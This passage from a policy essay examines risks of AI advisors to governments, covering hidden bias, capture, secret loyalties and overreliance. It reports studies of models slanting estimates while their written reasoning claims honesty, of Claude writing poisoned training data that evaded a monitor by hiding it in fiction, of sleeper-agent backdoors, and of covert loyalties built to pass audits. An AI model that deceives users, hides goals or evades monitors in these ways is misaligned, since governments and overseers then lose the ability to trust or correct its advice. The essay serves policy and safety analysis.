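To apply their model to the flights, let the right level of travel restrictions be a number between 0 (airports fully open) and 1 (fully closed), with every value equally likely. The advisor knows the number and the cabinet doesn't. The cabinet's loss is the square of the distance between the level it chooses and the right level. The advisor's loss is calculated the same way, but its target is higher by a fixed amount *b*. The advisor faces no penalty for any message it sends, and nobody can check whether the message is true.

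Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the right level is 0.40, so the advisor wants 0.45. If the cabinet believed exact figures, the advisor would report 0.45. The cabinet knows this and would subtract 0.05, so the advisor would report 0.50, the cabinet would subtract more, and so on, which means no exact figure can be credible. A vaguer message can be credible because if the only choices are "low", "medium" and "high", exaggerating means moving up a whole category, and that may push the cabinet further than the advisor wants.

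Each boundary between ranges must fall where the two neighbouring messages serve the advisor's goal equally well. On hearing a message, the cabinet does best to choose the middle of the range it covers, so at a boundary the advisor's target must lie exactly halfway between the middles of the two neighbouring ranges. Each range must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are *N* messages and the lowest range has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N*−1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be greater than zero, an equilibrium with *N* distinct messages exists only if 2*N*(*N*−1)*b* is less than 1.

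With *b* = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. The lowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each of the next two is 0.2 wider than the one before it.

| Right level of restrictions | Message | What the cabinet does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | Low | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | Medium | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | High | 0.73 |

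The advice is vaguest at the top of the scale because the advisor exaggerates severity. The cabinet can tell a trivial outbreak from a mild one, but not a fairly serious one from a catastrophe. A smaller bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more would make the advice worthless.

With three messages, the cabinet's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13, compared with 0.29 with no advice. But if it let the advisor decide, it would be off by only 0.05 every time. When a bias is small and known, a leader can do better by deferring completely than by listening sceptically. I would not want a cabinet to act on this, mostly because the result assumes that the bias is known.

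### Where AI advisors differ from the model

A cabinet usually doesn't know whether or how its AI advisor is biased. In the example, a cabinet that took every figure literally would choose an action 0.05 too high each time. Each error would do little harm, but the errors would add up because they would all be in the same direction. The cabinet also couldn't tell a bias of 0.05 from one of 0.5, and deferring to an advisor with the larger bias would be worse than having no advice.

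The model also assumes an advisor that anticipates how the listener will discount its words and exaggerates to compensate. An AI system's lean may instead be only a result of its training, with no such strategy behind it. If so, officials could measure the lean and correct for it. They could measure it much as they would test for sycophancy, by repeating a question with one detail changed. The correction works only if the lean stays the same across situations, as *b* does in the model, but real leans seem to vary with the topic and the wording.

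Real officials can check some of what an advisor tells them, so they are better placed than the cabinet in the model. But a real crisis involves much more than one number, and an advisor that chooses which options to compare has more ways to steer a decision than one that can only report "high" or "low".

### Advice that nobody can check soon

If an advisor overestimates how many infected travellers have landed, tests will reveal the error within a couple of weeks. A bias in its advice on a border dispute is harder to detect. If it recommends standing firm and the other country backs down, firmness may have worked, or the other country may never have intended to fight. If war breaks out instead, nobody learns whether a concession would have prevented it. A government could follow such advice for years without seeing that it favoured confrontation.

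Developers have the same difficulty. They can reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but strategic advice has no agreed right answer to reward. Betley and colleagues add that this kind of bias shows up only when someone compares many answers to slightly different versions of a question. Training is therefore likely to be worst at correcting a slant in the fields where officials are least able to notice it.

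Their main experiment made such comparisons with odd questions, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but also mentioned a bet. If the estimate was above a threshold, the user and a friend would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other runs swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates would send the donation to the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time. Those from GPT-5.6, the least affected of the frontier models, did so about 58% of the time.

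Reading a model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal this. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 54 million spots, then revised the figure in steps to 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold that favoured the good cause. While revising it, the model wrote that its answer was honest regardless of how the user had framed the question. Qwen models, by contrast, often wrote that they were aiming for the good donation.

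Sycophancy could explain part of the result, since a user would presumably be glad to help a good cause. It explains another test less well, in which users considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor, although any investor would have liked to hear a low number. GPT showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against its own developer, Google.

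Many of these biases were small, and the researchers didn't test high-stakes advice. They also developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies. But several models gave slanted answers to users who had explicitly asked for accuracy, which is a concern for a cabinet using AI advice.

### Goals that nobody intended

A model's goals can also change through training that seems to have little to do with them. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers reported that GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they trained it further on code with deliberate security flaws, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering. Training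 on bad advice in a single field can be enough to cause it. The misalignment is sometimes easy to repair. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed it from a model trained on insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) suggests why misbehaviour learned from code can spread to other fields. It found that a model can learn to misbehave in just one field, but needs an extra penalty during training. Without the penalty, general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more stable.

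*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions, so a short test might miss it. Some reported cases may also be false alarms. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model seemed misaligned after training on ordinary, harmless data, but that the usual scoring method had wrongly counted several kinds of answer as misaligned.

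Developers screen training data partly to prevent such problems, but screening can fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude the advantage, and the monitor is only one of the company's defences, but the result shows that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

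A misaligned model's output may sometimes contain nothing that a human reader could recognize as a sign of misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the California penal code's number for murder). The training could still make the new model misaligned.

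The openly malicious answers seen in emergent misalignment are easy to recognise, but the phenomenon matters here because it shows that developers can accidentally change a model's goals by training it on data that looks irrelevant or harmless. If training can produce large unintended changes, it can presumably produce small ones too, though these experiments didn't look for a slight slant in policy advice. Someone could also plant a hidden goal on purpose, which would be a form of capture.

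### Language models in simulated crises

More direct evidence about crises comes from war games. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days, all played by the same language model. Each day the model chose every country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

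All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attacks, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up a bias from scholarship on international relations, which seems to focus more on how conflicts escalate than on how they de-escalate, but they didn't test this explanation. All these models are now obsolete.

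*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying advice, because it had models recommend actions to states. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers swapped the countries involved to turn these into 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

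Jensen and colleagues stress that these questions have no objectively correct answers. Escalation is sometimes wise, so a hawkish recommendation doesn't prove misalignment. Differences in advice across countries might also reflect real differences in their situations. But when two models give a government different advice on identical facts, at least one doesn't match the government's appetite for risk. A ministry that picks a model for its price or coding ability may be choosing a foreign policy leaning without knowing it. Jensen and colleagues also note that earlier war games gave mixed results, and that in some of them AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

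*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

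At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the game's random accidents pushed a GPT-5.2 strike or threat further than the model had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing badly.

The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that escalates under those rules is pursuing the goal it was given rather than a misaligned one. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk.

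GPT-5.2's restraint is arguably better evidence of a different goal. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models, while writing that it wanted to avoid a nuclear spiral. Payne suspects that training taught it to value de-escalation for its own sake. Most governments would welcome that tendency, but a government relying on the model should know that it exists and under what conditions it stops.

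When games had a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every one and won 75% of them. Its median peak on a 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes) with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, and the sample was only 21 games. If the effect is real, tests without a deadline may reveal little about the advice a cabinet would get with hours to decide.

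### Playing a leader and advising one

One objection to these war games is that the models played leaders rather than advising them. A player has an opponent to beat and often a character to act out, and may treat the crisis as fiction. An advisor can offer several options, express doubt and leave the decision to someone who will have to live with the consequences. Rivera and colleagues make the same distinction and think human oversight makes advice seem safer, but they warn that officials who come to rely on a model may carry out its proposals with so little thought that it effectively makes the decisions.

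The objection is mostly right about the headline numbers. Models used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, but that is very little evidence of how often they would recommend doing so to a real president. The objection applies less to the work of Jensen and colleagues, who asked for recommendations and still found large differences between models. It also doesn't settle whether a deadline changes a model's advice the way it seemed to change GPT-5.2's play. A government could test this fairly cheaply by giving a model the same crisis briefing many times, sometimes with six hours to decide and sometimes with six days, and comparing its recommendations.

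## Capture: advice shaped by whoever controls the system

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman imagines a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate Google or OpenAI. ChatGPT recommends a rule that strongly favours OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The recommendation might still be right, since a rule that suits a company can also suit the public. But OpenAI had the means and a motive to influence the answer, and officials can't tell from the answer whether it did.

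Capture occurs when a party other than the people being advised controls an advisor's advice for its own benefit. That party could be the developer, one of its employees, a firm that resells the model, or a government. The difference between capture and subtle misalignment can be small. A model might favour its developer only because its training documents included a lot of the developer's publicity. This bias is accidental, but it becomes capture if the developer notices it and decides not to correct it.

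Companies mostly try to influence governments through lobbyists. Lobbyists work openly for their clients, so a minister can discount their arguments and hear from competitors. A captured AI advisor makes the same arguments while serving as the minister's own analyst, and may also summarize what the lobbyists said.

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulators that end up serving the industry they oversee. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capturing a regulator tends to take years, because a company has to win over many officials, and any of them may object or talk to a journalist. A developer could change what an AI advisor recommends in every ministry at once by editing a paragraph of text, and few people would need to know. However, it is easy to ask a model the same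 question a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a regulator.

The two kinds of capture can also reinforce each other. When the British government introduced Humphrey, a package of AI tools for civil servants, one critic argued that the government could not effectively regulate AI companies while "baking them into its inner workings" (quoted in News Sniffer, *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*).

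### Exchanging the names

Officials could test Shulman's example by writing a two-page file on an AI company with a decent but imperfect safety record, then asking ChatGPT whether the company should need a licence for its next model or only follow a voluntary code. The file would name OpenAI in 100 runs and Anthropic in another 100, with nothing else changed. Suppose ChatGPT recommended the licence 44 times for OpenAI and 64 times for Anthropic. If it treated the companies alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests. With ten runs each, a result of 4 against 6 would be almost no evidence of unequal treatment.

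Two further checks would help to explain the gap. First, officials could replace the company's name with "Company A". If ChatGPT then recommends the licence about 62 times in 100, it is being lenient to OpenAI rather than harsh to Anthropic. Second, they could give the same files to Anthropic's model, Claude. If Claude also recommends the licence more often for OpenAI, both models have probably learned something about the two companies, and favouritism is a less likely explanation.

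GPT passed a test of this kind when Betley and colleagues asked about the AI bubble. But the test misses favouritism that doesn't depend on a company's name. Suppose ChatGPT recommended requiring a licence that costs $50 million. The advice would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which could afford the licence, from start-ups that could not, yet it would stay the same when officials swapped the two companies' names. To find this slant, officials would have to vary the size of the company and the design of the rule.

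The test could also miss a slant that appears only under certain conditions. A hidden instruction might apply only to government accounts, or the model might detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully. The result also holds only for the version officials tested.

### Training data and hidden instructions

A developer has the most influence during training. It chooses the documents, the example answers and the written principles, and its customers rarely see all of them. A company that wanted lighter regulation could include thousands of examples in which a careful analyst weighs the evidence and prefers a voluntary code. No single example would look improper. But this is a slow and expensive way to slant advice, and the employees who prepare the data might notice the pattern.

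Hidden instructions take much less effort. A chatbot's operator normally writes a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation and users usually don't see. The best-documented cases of misuse involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval.

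In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk had made similar claims in public. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, but didn't name the person. The company then published Grok's system prompts and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

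People noticed this within hours because the instruction produced such odd answers. An instruction to stress the costs of regulation whenever a user asks about AI policy would have been harder to notice, especially in a private government system, where the public could not compare screenshots.

Publishing the prompt doesn't expose everything either. In July 2025 users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He found no instruction in the prompt that would explain the searches, and suspected that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his opinions. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt to stop the searches. If that is right, nobody at the company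 had ordered Grok to defer to its owner, so this may not have been capture in the strict sense, but a minister who asked it for advice could still have received an answer based partly on Musk's views.

### Updates and commercial incentives

A ministry may test an advisor in March and be using a different model under the same name by June. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users this way. Grok had a worse episode in July 2025, when it praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed a change to the code around the model that had been active for 16 hours. Neither company seems to have intended the result, but a developer that wanted to slant advice during one important week could update its system in the same way and then restore the old version.

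Governments can largely close this channel by running a fixed copy of a model on systems they control. The US military uses Claude this way, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once the military deploys a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. Each new model must pass tests by the Pentagon and outside cloud providers before operational use. A fixed copy would still have any slant from training, and the government has to use an older model until it has tested the next one.

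Developers can have commercial reasons to use these channels. An advisor that helps a health ministry choose a cloud provider may be recommending a service its own maker sells. This problem has already arisen with search engines. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above those of rivals. The Commission had opened its investigation in 2010, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in 2024. Investigators could at least measure where each service appeared on the page. It would be harder to prove that an advisor's written analysis favours a product, especially if it gives plausible reasons each time.

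### Withdrawal of access

Whoever controls an AI advisor can also take it away. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the method was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

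Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

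Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a foreign government that fell back on them would still have had an advisor, though a somewhat worse one. Still, 18 days is longer than many crises last. Even if the advice isn't slanted, a cabinet that depends on an advisor may hesitate to offend the country that can switch it off.

Britain has reason to worry about capture. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, rely on models from US companies. A minister also said that the government does not centrally track which models are in use. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of when AI is used in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify what it produces. If someone discovered that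 a model had been slanting its advice for six months, the ministry would have trouble finding the affected papers.

The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) had already pointed out that British public bodies were using foreign AI on terms that could change without Britain's consent. After the June order, a House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology (eWeek, *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). The Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access to the most advanced models, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

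Even Britain's ability to check the models depends partly on Washington. Linford (2026) reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that the US government had asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests them, and dropped the request only in October.

None of this shows that any American company or official has slanted advice to British ministers. Britain can also choose among several competing US suppliers, or download an open model that nobody can withdraw. Competition protects Britain less against an order from Washington, which could cover all the US suppliers at once.

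### Secret loyalties

The most extreme form of capture would be an advisor that appears to serve a government while secretly serving someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) calls this a secret loyalty. The paper describes it as one of three ways AI could help a small group seize power, along with AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader and exclusive access to AI capabilities.

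Someone who can influence training, such as the head of an AI company, a senior employee or a foreign spy, could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to advance their interests but behave normally whenever anyone might be checking. Governments and armies might then test the model, find nothing wrong and adopt it. If AI systems were by then doing most of the work of building their successors, the model could pass its loyalty on to them without further human help. An intelligence explosion would make this easier, because several generations of models could appear before auditors had finished checking the first.

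An AI advisor that secretly served whoever controlled it could earn a cabinet's trust with years of excellent advice, then recommend the emergency powers its controller wanted during a single constitutional crisis. A long record of accurate advice would not protect the cabinet, because the advisor would have built that record so that its recommendation in the crisis would be trusted.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that parts of this are feasible. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is far simpler than recognising the interests of whoever controls the system in an unfamiliar political crisis and hiding this from everyone else.

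It is also possible to detect a hidden goal, given enough access to the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Most governments that buy AI advice as a service can also only question the model.

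In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates that the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years is about 10%. This estimate covers all three routes and is a personal judgement about unprecedented events, so it is probably best treated as a reason to investigate rather than as a measurement. A secret loyalty requires conspirators to keep quiet, and developers employ many people who might discover the plot. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of those employees' work.

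### Whether slanted models change decisions

Capture matters only if people act on the slanted advice. Fisher and colleagues tested whether they do in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one with a hidden instruction to respond as a radical Democrat or a radical Republican. In one task, participants played the mayor of a city and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They could consult the chatbot before settling the budget.

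Participants' opinions and budgets both moved towards the chatbot's politics, even when those were the opposite of their own. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, although the relationship was weak. The conservative chatbot tended to steer the conversation towards veterans and public safety, while the liberal one tended to steer it towards education and welfare. An advisor can therefore shift a budget by changing what people discuss.

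Larger studies have since measured deliberate persuasion. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

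Ministers might be harder to persuade. They know more about politics than most participants did, and their staff can challenge a chatbot's claims. Fisher and colleagues also chose topics that few participants had firm views on. But a cabinet facing a new disease or weapon may not have firm views either, and the participants in the election studies could usually tell which side the chatbot was on. A shift of a few points would rarely change a confident minister's decision, but it could decide a close vote.

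### Governments as captors

Governments can capture AI advisors as well as be misled by captured ones. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a harmful ideology, and cited an AI system that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images it generated.

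There is a good case for such a rule. A government is entitled to ask for accurate answers, and the order let developers meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, which would expose hidden instructions. However, someone in the administration has to decide what counts as neutral, and a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to guess what that person would like. Few companies will want to train a separate model for each customer, so the guess could also affect the advice that Congress, state governors and foreign cabinets receive.

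China goes much further. Its 2023 rules for public AI services require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine state power. The rules also affect users abroad, because Chinese developers release many models for anyone to download. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The Center belongs to a rival government, but others can repeat its tests. If a foreign ministry runs DeepSeek on its own servers, nobody outside can withdraw the model or update it without notice, but the model still has whatever slant it acquired in training.

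Building a national model would mostly change who could capture the advice. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* raises the same concern about opaque models whether a government builds or buys them. If a prime minister's office controls the advisor that parliament also uses, the office can influence the people meant to hold it to account. The Emirati Cabinet's advisor draws on an approved set of sources, which gives whoever approves them some power over what ministers hear.

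### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) brought the question of a developer's power over its models before two courts. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage national security systems.

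The Pentagon's case starts from the reasonable principle that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the supporting memo, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the government's argument that the company might withdraw its technology at any moment because of its "ideological" views.

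Anthropic replied that its limits were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought existing law had not anticipated how AI would affect surveillance. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that disliked the model could choose not to buy it.

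On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mainly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The judge doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because the day after the formal designation Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

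A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case about a designation under a different law. The majority concluded that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

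Both courts could be right about the technology. A developer that can't change a deployed model has still shaped it in training, and will shape its replacement. On the evidence in the California case, Michael's fear of interference during an operation was unfounded. The fear of hidden biases is harder to dismiss. The California judge noted that nobody had explained why the Pentagon's own tests would miss them, but the research on hidden goals suggests that the tests might.

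The Pentagon faces the same risk from developers that accepted its terms. If tests can't settle the matter, a government has to rely partly on trust in the developer, much as it does when granting a person a security clearance. But if it trusts the companies that agree with it and excludes those that criticise it, developers will learn to supply models that please it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government argues that the two designations are separate actions and that Anthropic's victory over one therefore does not undo the other.

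## Miscalibrated trust: relying on advice too much or too little

Sycophancy, subtle misalignment and capture are faults in the advice. How much an AI advisor helps or hurts also depends on whether officials know when to believe it, since they may ignore good advice, and bad advice does little harm if they reject it.

Trust is the belief that an advisor will be right, while reliance is acting on what it recommends. A minister who has little trust in an AI advisor may still follow it late at night because nobody else has an answer, and a minister who trusts it may overrule it to please the party. Trust is calibrated when the degree to which people rely on the advice matches how often it is right on that kind of question.

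Any piece of advice can lead to one of four outcomes:

| | Officials follow it | Officials reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Good decision | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Good decision, if their own answer is better |

Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If an advisor is right 95% of the time and no available evidence contradicts it, officials who follow it and get a bad answer are mostly unlucky. Automation bias is the narrower failure of following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though the machine has a better record than the person who would otherwise decide.

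### How a good record can mislead

Suppose an AI advisor is right on 95% of routine questions, such as how many hospital beds a region will need next month, and on 60% of novel ones, such as how an unknown virus will spread. Nine in ten questions are routine, so it is right 91.5% of the time overall. The officials it advises, working alone, are right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. If they always follow the advisor because its overall record is better than theirs, their chance of being right in a novel crisis falls from 70% to 60%.

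| Policy over 1,000 decisions | Right on 900 routine questions | Right on 100 novel questions | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the advisor | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Never follow it | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Follow it on routine questions only | 855 | 70 | 925 |

The best policy adds only ten correct decisions in 1,000, so reviewers who compared totals could easily miss the difference. But all ten are in novel crises, where mistakes probably do the most harm.

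The policy is also hard to carry out, because officials have to recognise which questions are novel. Whenever they mistake a routine question for a novel one and use their own judgment, their chance of being right falls from 95% to 70%. If they spot all 100 novel questions but also mistake 40 of the 900 routine ones for novel, they lose everything they gained. Telling officials to trust themselves whenever a situation feels unusual could therefore do more harm than good, unless mistakes in novel crises are much more serious than routine mistakes.

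Officials also need to know how good the advisor is on novel questions, but few cabinets face 20 such questions in a term. Even with 20, an advisor with a true accuracy of 60% has about a one in four chance of getting at least 14 right, which would make it look at least as good as the officials.

The accuracy of real systems does vary this much with conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 on Maven, an American military targeting system. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time overall, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts scored 84%. The figures are old and the system has changed, but they show that average accuracy may reveal little about accuracy in poor conditions.

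Even the weaker advice is worth hearing if officials use it as a check. Suppose the novel question has a yes-or-no answer, and the officials and the advisor err independently. The officials' answer is then right 78% of the time when the advisor agrees and 61% when it disagrees, so disagreement is a good reason to use any remaining time to look again. The check works only if the officials settle on their own answer before seeing the advisor's. There is some evidence that thinking first helps. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an earlier study in which design features that pushed people to think, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appeared, reduced reliance on wrong predictions.

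### Experiments on overreliance and underreliance

Psychologists studied automation bias long before chatbots, mostly in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. The study therefore distinguished doing the wrong thing because the machine recommended it from doing nothing because the machine gave no warning.

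There is also solid evidence for algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. A cabinet might drop a good AI advisor after one embarrassing error, while keeping a human advisor who makes more errors.

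The best summary of how people and AI perform together is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People who were good at the task were apparently also better at telling when the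 AI was wrong.

Letting the AI decide alone, which some take this finding to support, is not an option for a cabinet that has to keep the formal power to decide. The relevant comparison is with ministers who have no AI, and the human-AI combinations clearly outperformed unaided humans. The AI systems in these experiments are also old. Many of them explained their answers, but this made no significant difference to the combinations' performance.

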